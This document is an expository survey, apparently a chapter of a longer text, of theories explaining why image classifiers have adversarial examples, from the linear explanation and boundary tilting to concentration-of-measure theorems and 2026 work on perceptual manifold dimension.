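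Suppose a two-class classifier takes images of CIFAR-10 size, so $n = 3{,}072$, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. With the usual $\epsilon$ of 8/255, the worst-case perturbation shifts the score by $8/255 \times 0.1 \times 3{,}072 \approx 9.6$. If the score for the right class starts at 3, the classifier is 95% confident. The attack lowers that score to −6.6 and the confidence to about 0.1%, although each pixel value contributes at most about 0.003 to the change.

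Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the classifier's confidence. If every value moves by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.17. A shift of that size in the harmful direction lowers the confidence by about one percentage point. The worst-case shift is $\sqrt{n}$ times larger, here about 55 times. Training on noise therefore gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ to every pixel, and the fast gradient sign method still produced an error rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% when the network was trained without noise.

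Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers choose components that keep them nearly linear because such networks are easier to train. The most common component, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. To see the effect of this near-linearity, Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 along the gradient-sign direction and plotted the ten logits. The plots consisted of straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes instead of appearing in the scattered "pockets" proposed in the earlier paper.

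Broad regions would also help to explain transfer. To fool a model, a perturbation only has to be large enough and point roughly along the model's gradient, and models that learn the same task from similar data should end up with similar weights. For contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near stored points. It still misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits.

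### How linear are deep networks?

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and inside each one the network computes an exactly linear function plus a constant. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm that finds every region that a straight line passes through. They drew lines from test images to versions altered by the fast gradient sign method, counted the regions per unit of length, and did the same for random perturbations of equal size.

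They argued that if the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial copy would lie in the same region. But the lines between them crossed many regions, usually more than the random lines did. For ordinarily trained networks on one of their two datasets, the median ratio of regions crossed by the adversarial lines to those crossed by the random lines was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

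Counting regions can overstate how far a network is from linear, since neighbouring regions can have almost identical slopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average error of more than 250%. This rules out the literal version of the explanation, in which the gradient at the image describes the network all the way to the adversarial example.

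A looser version of the linear explanation still holds. The comparison covers the whole gradient, but the attack depends only on the slope along its own direction, and thousands of gradient entries can change without changing the sign of that slope. The one-step attack fools most undefended networks, so the loss evidently keeps rising far enough along that direction to change the prediction. However, a single step seldom produces a chosen class on ImageNet, which shows how rough the linear approximation is.

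In the same experiments, networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear regions over the same distance, so the more robust networks were also more linear. This is harder to reconcile with the explanation that vulnerable networks are "too linear". The formula $\epsilon m n$ suggests an answer, because it depends on the size of the weights, and a linear function with a shallow slope is hard to attack. On this reading, steepness makes a network vulnerable, and linearity only makes the steep direction easy to find. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether linearity contributes to robustness, results from it, or shares a cause with it.

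### A linear classifier without adversarial examples

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) accepted that classifiers behave almost linearly and asked whether this makes them vulnerable. They pointed out that the score grows with the number of inputs, just as the worst-case shift does. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as one from CIFAR-10, so the worst-case shift in the example above would rise from 9.6 to 472. But if the weights and typical pixel values stay the same, the starting score also rises, from 3 to 147, and the smallest budget that flips the prediction remains about 2.5 levels out of 255.

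They checked this by enlarging MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. At both sizes, linear support vector machines had an error rate of 2.7%, and an attacker had to change each pixel by about 0.16 on average to get 99% of the digits misclassified. Adding pixels therefore doesn't by itself make a linear classifier easier to fool. (Theorems that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions rest on different arguments, which the next section covers.) The objection doesn't affect the contrast with random noise, because the factor of $\sqrt{n}$ doesn't depend on the starting score.

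Tanay and Griffin then constructed a classification problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 by 100 image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class separates them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and roughly equal weights on the right. Following its gradient turns the black half grey and then white, at which point the image actually belongs to the other class.

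The example is artificial, but it refutes the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient for adversarial examples to exist. Their weaker claim, that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples, still holds. Whether a particular model has them depends on how its weights relate to the data.

Tanay and Griffin also doubted that linear classifiers and deep networks suffer from the same problem. The perturbations that turn a 3 into a 7 for a linear model are visible and look like the average 3 minus the average 7. The ones that fool GoogLeNet are invisible in the image and, viewed on their own, look like fine-grained noise.

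### Tilted boundaries

Their own explanation starts from the fact that images fill only a small part of the input space. Photographs vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Weights on the low-variance directions barely affect accuracy, because the images' components along those directions are close to zero, but they can greatly change the distance between an image and the decision boundary.

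Suppose one class sits at $u = -1$, the other sits at $u = 1$, and every image has $v = 0$. A classifier that uses the sign of $u$ has its boundary at distance 1 from every image. A classifier that uses the sign of $u + 10v$ labels every image the same way, but a change of length 0.1, almost all of it along $v$, crosses its boundary. Tanay and Griffin call this tilting. In their numerical example, the data vary a million times less along one direction than along another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the points but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

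Real classifiers also have tilted boundaries. Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s and measured the angle between each machine's weight vector and the line joining the two class averages. The angle was about 4 degrees with the heaviest penalty on large weights and 83 degrees with one of the lightest. Test error was lowest at a penalty between the two. With lighter penalties than that, the classifier overfitted, and the changes needed to fool it became faint and noise-like, as they are for GoogLeNet. The effect was most extreme after a common preprocessing step that rescales every direction to equal variance. The resulting classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but a change on the order of $10^{-18}$ was enough to flip its classification of a digit. That figure is partly due to numerical rounding, which left traces of variance in directions that should have had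 none.

For deep networks, boundary tilting was only a hypothesis. Nobody knew how to measure the angle of a curved boundary as they could for a flat one, and penalising large weights helped only when the classifier worked directly on pixel values. The link to overfitting is also hard to reconcile with the transfer of adversarial examples between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that overfitted models should make unrelated mistakes, but networks trained on different halves of MNIST make many of the same mistakes. Possibly, the two halves have the same low-variance directions, and both networks' boundaries tilt along them.

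*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extended the idea by conjecturing that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. As the conjecture predicts, training against stronger attacks produced networks whose adversarial examples lie closer to the region of real images. The next model predicts the same result for a somewhat different reason.

### The dimpled manifold model

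Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a picture for nonlinear networks. In it, natural images lie on or near a manifold, a thin and possibly curved sheet with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. They trained a network to separate red and blue clusters of points arranged like a chessboard on a flat sheet halfway up a box. The decision boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones, instead of forming the vertical walls one might expect between the colours.

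The dimpled manifold model divides training into two phases. In the "clinging" phase, which is usually fast, the decision boundary moves towards the low-dimensional sheet near which the images lie. Wherever the boundary is on the wrong side of some points, training pushes it towards them, in a direction roughly perpendicular to the boundary. In the slower "dimpling" phase, the boundary bends around clusters of points. Shallow dimples are easier to form than walls, and they are enough to separate the classes if the network's output changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the sheet.

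That steepness would explain several puzzles. Adversarial examples are close to the original images because a short step off the sheet reaches the boundary. They don't resemble the target class because the step is perpendicular to the direction of that class's real images. On this account, adversarial training mostly deepens the dimples, so that the shortest path across the boundary runs partly along the sheet and starts to change the image in ways people can recognise. The model also offers a geometric explanation of an experiment with deliberately wrong labels, which a later section describes.

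Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly in a two-layer network trained on points along a line or on a plane. They plotted the decision boundary as it first clung to the line or plane and then formed dimples. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, too many to plot, so for a ResNet-50 they tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. That fits the two phases, although the distance was already small before training began.

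For real images, they also had to approximate the manifold, so they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to $k$ numbers and reconstructs it. They ran PGD with its steps restricted to this approximate manifold and measured how much of an ordinary perturbation lies along it.

| Dataset | Pixel values, $n$ | Sheet dimensions, $k$ | $\sqrt{n/k}$ | Perturbation length ÷ its part along the sheet | Distance when confined to the sheet ÷ ordinary distance |
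|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Attacks confined to the sheet needed changes about four to six times as large as unrestricted attacks did, while attacks confined to directions off the sheet needed changes only 1% to 3% larger. The changes along the sheet made visual sense, such as colouring a plane and shortening its wings to make it look like a bird.

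Chance alone would produce large ratios, so these numbers are weaker support than they appear. Almost any direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a thin sheet, and the expected ratio for a random direction is about $\sqrt{n/k}$. Shamir and colleagues report that only CIFAR-10 exceeds it. The distances in the last column add little, because if a network is roughly linear near the image, confining the attack to the sheet should multiply the distance by about the same ratio, whatever the boundary looks like elsewhere. The results for natural images are therefore what one would expect if the gradient pointed off the sheet no more than a random direction does. They are compatible with a boundary that stays close to the sheet, but also with other boundaries.

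The approximate sheet is another weak point. The autoencoders for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were trained on two classes each, and nobody knows how closely their output follows the real set of natural images. Shamir and colleagues also left transfer as the main open problem. They hoped the shared shape of the image manifold would help solve it, but the model doesn't explain why two networks would have dimples in similar places.

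### Why training picks vulnerable solutions

Both geometric pictures describe where the decision boundary ends up. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a deep network can in principle represent a robust function, but training isn't guaranteed to find it. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that in one simple setting, training does not find such a function.

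Their networks have two layers of weights with ReLUs in between and sort inputs into two classes. The $m$ training examples (here $m$ counts examples, not weight size) lie at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin in $d$ dimensions and are nearly at right angles to one another. It is easy to construct a robust network for such data by giving each example its own neuron, with a threshold high enough that only that example activates it. An attacker then needs a perturbation whose length is a fixed fraction of $\sqrt{d}$. No network could improve on this by more than a constant factor, because the distances between the examples are themselves only on the order of $\sqrt{d}$.

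To predict what training does instead, Vardi and colleagues used an earlier theorem about implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. With the usual kinds of loss, and with infinitely small steps, once training classifies every example correctly it heads towards a solution of the conditions for

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

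where $\theta$ contains all the weights, $N_\theta$ is the network's output and the labels $y_i$ are 1 or −1. In words, it looks for small weights that still give every training example a clear score. (It may stop at a point that satisfies the standard conditions for a minimum without being one, and the proof covers all such points.) For a linear classifier, small weights and a large distance to the boundary amount to the same thing. In a network with a hidden layer they can conflict.

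To see why, suppose $d = 3{,}072$ and there are $m = 1{,}000$ examples, all exactly at right angles to each other. The robust network needs a strong neuron for every example, which brings the quantity to be minimised to about 1,000. A network can also fit the data with a single weight vector, $w = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i y_i x_i$, which adds up the examples with their labels as signs. This takes only two neurons, for which the same quantity is about 1.1. The robust network withstands any perturbation up to length 13.9, but a perturbation of length $\sqrt{d/m}$, or about 1.75, can flip the two-neuron network's prediction.

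The low-norm solution is vulnerable because it shares its weights among all the examples. A perturbation made of a small piece of every example barely changes the input, but its effects add up, much as the pixel changes do in the linear explanation. Vardi and colleagues prove that such a perturbation, $z = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$ with a suitable small $\eta$, flips the prediction on every training example in any network that satisfies the conditions, however many neurons it has. Its length is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}$ when the classes are of comparable size. Like a universal perturbation, the same pattern works for all the examples. It also depends only on the training data, so it transfers to every two-layer network that training could reach.

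The theorem's assumptions are far from practice. It covers only two-layer networks and their training points, and it allows at most about a third as many examples as dimensions, even when the examples are exactly perpendicular. MNIST has over 70 times as many training images as dimensions, and the images are far from perpendicular. An extension allows larger datasets if few examples have exactly the minimum score of 1. In experiments, the same perturbation also flipped almost all the examples in datasets with many more examples than dimensions, and the perturbation size needed didn't change with the network's width.

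Later proofs relax some of these conditions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) shows that, for clustered data, the same bias can lead a two-layer network to a solution that classifies new data well but is still vulnerable. This is closer to practice, where the networks people attack are accurate on test images. *Feature Averaging* (2024) shows that, for data with $k$ clusters, a network exists that withstands perturbations on the order of $\sqrt{d}$, but gradient descent reaches one that only withstands perturbations smaller by a factor on the order of $\sqrt{k}$. All of these results concern networks with two layers of weights, so they prove that ordinary training can cause the problem, but not that it does so in the deep networks people use.

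### Evidence from 2026

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) tested a geometric prediction on full-sized image classifiers. It measured perceptual manifolds, the sets of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a given class, including many that a person would not recognize as anything. If these sets extend in far more directions than natural images do, a small change to almost any image could move it into the wrong class's set. More robust models should then have sets with fewer dimensions.

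Among CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, and ImageNet models showed a similar pattern, although nobody had trained the models to reduce this number. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 models had sets with far more dimensions than natural images. One estimate, based on how evenly the variation is spread over different directions, gave about 250 dimensions for their sets and about 10 for natural images. Another, based on distances between neighbouring points, gave about 150 and 24.

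The finding supports the general view of Shamir and colleagues that classifiers assign confident labels to vast regions off the image manifold. But it is a correlation, and adversarial training could shrink these regions and improve robustness through separate mechanisms. We also can't tell from a region's dimension whether its boundary lies close to the images.

The linear explanation has also become somewhat more precise. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained small networks with no nonlinear parts, which had to pass information about many classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The networks were more than 95% accurate on a synthetic task, and the researchers could recompute the true answer after every perturbation to confirm that the attack hadn't changed the correct class.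 The most damaging perturbation for these networks can be calculated in advance with linear algebra, and the ones that PGD found matched it closely, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and random perturbations scored 0).

The compressed networks were linear by design, so that result can't show that deep classifiers behave linearly. It does show how these networks differ from Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white example, which is equally linear but has no adversarial examples. The classifier in that example gave no weight to pixels that had no bearing on the class. In the compressed networks, evidence for one class also changed the scores of others, and the attacks exploited that overlap.

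## Are adversarial examples unavoidable when inputs have many dimensions?

The proofs about training in the previous section leave open whether a better training method could avoid adversarial examples. From 2018 onwards, several groups tried to prove the stronger claim that every possible classifier has them once the input has enough dimensions. Their theorems rely on assumptions about how images are spread through the input space, and natural images appear to violate them.

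### Concentration of measure

The theorems use a geometric fact called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that takes up at least half of the space.

On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so with $n$ coordinates each one has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. In three dimensions this is 0.58, and points lie at all heights above and below the equator. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, where the typical size is 0.018, so almost the whole surface of the sphere lies in a thin band around the equator. The same is true for every other equator, since the choice of axis was arbitrary.

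Suppose we paint one hemisphere red, then extend the red region by 0.1 in every direction. It now covers 55% of the sphere in three dimensions, but in 3,072 dimensions it misses fewer than one point in seven million. An isoperimetric inequality shows that, of all regions covering half the sphere, a hemisphere grows the least when extended this way, so a region of any other shape would miss no more. Therefore, if a classifier assigns "cat" to a sizeable region that covers no more than half of the sphere, nearly every point in that region is within 0.1 of a point with a different label.

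### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested this idea on a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The two classes were spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. A rule that checks whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre classifies every point correctly.

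"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points from two concentric spheres, then tested it on 20 million new ones. The network classified all of the new points correctly. A version of PGD that kept each point on its own sphere, so that its true class could not change, still found errors. On the inner sphere, these errors were an average of 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

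Gilmer and colleagues proved that such closeness follows from even a small error rate. If a model classifies a fraction $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction $p$ of a bell curve lies. For 99% accuracy it is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is at most 0.10. To double that distance, a model would have to reduce its error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. The limit holds for any model, and the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to it.

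The theorem doesn't make errors unavoidable, since a model with perfect accuracy escapes it. Gilmer and colleagues produced one by training a network whose hidden units square their inputs. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

where the $z_i$ are rotated coordinates of the input. The network is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. With a fresh supply of training points at every step, all 500 coefficients ended up in that range. With only a million training points, more than 300 of them did not, yet the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. For a typical point, the wrong coefficients average out, but an attacker can move the point along the directions where they are wrong.

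When Gilmer and colleagues started the network at a perfect solution and trained it for 1,000 steps, its average loss fell but adversarial examples appeared. Training minimizes the average loss, which can fall even if the worst case gets worse.

Robustness also depends on the choice of method. Two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, but a point on the outer sphere is about 1.64 from a typical point on the inner one. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, therefore mislabels points on the outer sphere. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also starts from distances between points, but uses them to build a graph that separates the spheres, and obtains a robust classifier.

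### A theorem about every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that applies to perfect classifiers as well. Because pixel values run from 0 to 1, all images lie in a cube. The theorem makes two assumptions about a class $c$. First, its images have a probability density with a finite maximum, $U_c$, where 1 would mean that they fill the cube evenly. Second, the classifier assigns $c$ to at most half of the cube, which must be true of every class but one. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

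$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

(The published statement has $2\pi$ in the exponent, a slip that later authors corrected.)

Suppose ten classes each occupy a tenth of the cube, with their images spread evenly within it, so that $U_c = 10$. With $\epsilon = 1$, the formula guarantees that at least 93% of images are vulnerable for any classifier. The number of dimensions determines how faint a perturbation of length 1 can be, although it does not appear in the formula. Spread evenly, such a perturbation changes each value by about 4.6 levels out of 255 in a CIFAR-10 image and by about two-thirds of a level in an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

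For the L-infinity norm, the guarantee is much weaker. With a budget of 8/255, the formula gives about −4 even when $U_c$ has its smallest possible value of 1, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues showed that some regions of the cube grow about as slowly as the formula allows, so a better proof could not improve the general bound much. A somewhat better bound is possible for classes that occupy a very small share of the cube.

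The theorem also doesn't imply that higher resolution alone makes classifiers easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness grows in proportion to the L2 norm of the images. Doubling the width and height exactly doubles the L2 norm of the perturbation needed to defeat every classifier, so the change per pixel stays the same. Tanay and Griffin had found the same for linear classifiers. Ordinarily trained networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to weak training, because networks trained against attacks followed the predicted scaling.

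Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without training against attacks. Something other than dimension must explain the difference, and the researchers suggested the variety of the images, since a more varied class is more spread out and has a lower $U_c$. They concluded that the question in their title is ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

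### Natural images fill very little of the space

If a class is packed into a tiny part of the cube, $U_c$ is enormous and the guarantee disappears. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only for data concentrated in this way. If a classifier withstands L2 perturbations of size $\epsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of images, then a fraction $1-\delta$ of the images in at least one class must lie in a volume no larger than a constant times $e^{-n\epsilon}$.

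Images of a class are safe only if they lie at least $\epsilon$ inside the region with that label, and a high-dimensional region has almost all of its volume near its surface. Shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% leaves about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume. The safe images have to fit into a similarly tiny remainder.

Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if each class occupies a small volume and the classes are far enough apart. The separation is needed because two classes could otherwise occupy the same small region. Their proof doesn't give a practical way to find such a classifier for photographs, but they cite human vision as evidence that one exists, a claim that a later section examines.

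Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how little space real images occupy. For each class in three datasets, they rotated the axes to match the directions in which the images vary most, then computed the volume of the smallest box along those axes that held every image in the class. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about $10^{-1067}$, compared with 1 for the cube. The volumes were even smaller at higher resolutions. With volumes this small, Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives a negative number, so it doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples exist.

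These volumes are rough estimates. The method needs more images than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues generated at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals. New photographs could fall outside the box. But the formula would still be uninformative if the volumes were many orders of magnitude larger. The measurement doesn't show that the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, and the researchers consider this generally intractable to check.

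Even so, attacks became easier as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to four sizes and trained 192 networks, each on one size. For a ResNet-50 trained against attacks on the seed photographs, the root-mean-square change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell from about 4.0 levels out of 255 at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.7 at 400 by 400. The L2 length of the perturbation rose because the larger images have 39 times as many values, but it rose less than the L2 length of the images did. The cause could be the geometry of real images or the way networks process large inputs, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The theorems don't resolve this either, since their assumptions fail at every size tested.

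### Errors in random noise

Adding random noise to every pixel offers a way around the problem of tiny volumes. Shafahi and colleagues pointed out that the noise gives the set of images some volume, so a theorem can apply to the noisy copies. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out what a network's mistakes on such copies imply about nearby errors.

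Suppose a network classifies an image correctly but misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies, made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. If the decision boundary is flat, its L2 distance from the clean image is exactly

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\mu = 1\%$, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. An error rate of only 1% on noise of that length therefore implies an error 24 times closer to the image. In three dimensions, the result would not be surprising, because the noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary.

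This is the geometric version of the linear explanation's contrast between random noise and an attack. Nearly all of the noise moves the input parallel to the boundary, which can't change the label, while an attacker uses the whole perturbation to move the input perpendicular to it.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most results lay close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The largest deviation came from a network trained against attacks. Its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

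A single photograph can deviate much more from the formula. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle" at $\sigma = 0.08$. The formula puts the poodle boundary 0.246 away, and a targeted attack found a poodle at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about ten times closer than the formula predicted for the poodle. The formula gives the right scale for many images, but the errors a network makes on noisy copies may not reveal the nearest boundary.

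A related result for noisy copies holds whatever the shape of the boundary. If a network misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of them (less than half), then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. The median distance is largest when the boundary is flat, and the five networks that Ford and colleagues compared with this limit were already close to it. Because of the limit, a network that makes errors in noise must have adversarial examples for many noisy images. For clean images, the conclusion still depends on the boundary being roughly flat.

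It is hard to reduce errors in noise enough to move the decision boundary much farther away. At $\sigma = 0.1$, moving a flat boundary from a distance of 0.23 to 0.5 would require an error rate of about 3 in 10 million. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$, it reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. They also found an exception to the link between errors in noise and vulnerability to small perturbations. Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise, because its decision boundary is far from flat.

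### Networks with random weights

Another group of proofs assumes nothing about the images and instead assumes that the network's weights are random, as they are before training. According to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026), the first of these results, from 2020, covered fully connected networks with a fixed number of layers, each narrower than the one before. Work in 2021 relaxed the condition on width, and work in 2023 removed it.

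Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, took longer. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that they have adversarial examples too, though at a greater distance than necessary. In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel reduced the distance to the order of

$$\frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

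where $d$ is the number of input values. This is the root-mean-square value of the image's entries, so the whole perturbation is about as long as one typical pixel value, up to a constant that the proof doesn't specify. A random linear classifier already requires a change of that order, so no proof of this kind could do much better. They also proved that a single gradient step finds the perturbation, with a probability of at least 95%.

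A simplified version of the argument uses many tiny steps. The network has one output, and its sign gives the class. With high probability, three things are true of an image:

- the output is at most $a$ in absolute value
- the gradient has length at least $C$
- the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$

Following the gradient for that distance therefore changes the output by at least $\frac{2C}{3} \times \frac{2a}{C} = \frac{4a}{3}$, which is more than $a$, so the sign flips. As the image gets larger, its length as a vector grows, but the distance $2a/C$ doesn't.

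The proof requires a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness requirement excludes the ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would cover it.

A bigger limitation is that a network with random weights hasn't learned anything. Its two classes are arbitrary, and its outputs are small. Training increases the outputs on the training examples, which moves the boundary away from them, but it also changes the gradients, which can bring the boundary closer again. The theorem therefore shows that convolutional networks are vulnerable when training begins. The available proofs for trained networks, such as the one by Vardi and colleagues, cover only networks with two layers.

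### The dimension of what a network accepts

The link between robustness and the dimension of perceptual manifolds, which the previous section mentioned, comes from a March 2026 preprint by Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. It also blames high dimension for adversarial examples, but not that of the input space or of natural images. An input belongs to the perceptual manifold of a class if the network's confidence in that class exceeds a threshold, usually 90%:

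$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of input values. To sample this set, Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient that raises the probability of the class until it passed 90%. They measured the spread of the samples with the participation ratio,

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the samples' principal directions. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2. The ratio is thus an effective number of directions, in which a direction with little variance counts for little.

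An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy had a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Natural images of a class had only 10 to 20 dimensions, depending on the measure. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where a standard network had a ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 and natural images had about 20 dimensions. For CLIP, a meaningless string of letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

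Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set extending in nearly every direction must pass close to any image, which would explain why small perturbations can reach it. The evidence that more robust models tend to have lower-dimensional sets comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and random starting points also lay farther from the lower-dimensional sets. In the most robust networks, the ratio still averaged about 250, and only the lowest-dimensional classes, such as deer (80) and dogs (133), produced samples that people could recognise. Samples from the other classes mostly looked like noise.

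The correlation may partly reflect the sampling method. Random noise has almost the full 3,072 dimensions. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change makes it confident, the samples barely differ from the starting noise, and their participation ratio stays close to 3,072. The search has to alter the noise much more when a network resists small changes, which can lower the ratio. High dimension could then be a symptom of fragility instead of its cause. An experiment that reduced the dimension directly and then measured robustness would help separate cause from symptom, but the 18 networks also differ in many other ways.

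The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because the photographs in a dataset are only some of the inputs that people would call a dog. People still recognise a dog when the photograph is slightly noisy, so the full set of inputs they would call a dog extends a little way in all 3,072 directions, as does any robust classifier's set. The sets could differ in how far they extend in each direction, which the participation ratio measures only in part.

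To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues used a toy model in which the perceptual manifold is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the cube. The expected squared distance from a random point is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term shrinks as $d$ grows, because fewer directions remain in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In their simulation with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

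In ordinary L2 distance, that is a drop from about 22 to about 7. But a perturbation within the usual 8/255 limit has an L2 norm of at most 1.74, so the closest ellipsoid in the simulation is still about four times as far away as the attack can reach. The model reproduces the trend but doesn't explain why such small perturbations succeed.

Measurements on the real networks fit the explanation better for the highest-dimensional sets, where the squared distance from noise approached zero. Distances from natural images were similar but slightly smaller. For the lowest-dimensional sets, the squared distance from noise was about 600, an L2 distance of roughly 24, yet attacks within the budget still fool the most robust networks on some images. This is partly because an attack only has to make a wrong class the most likely one, which can happen well before the network is 90% confident in it.

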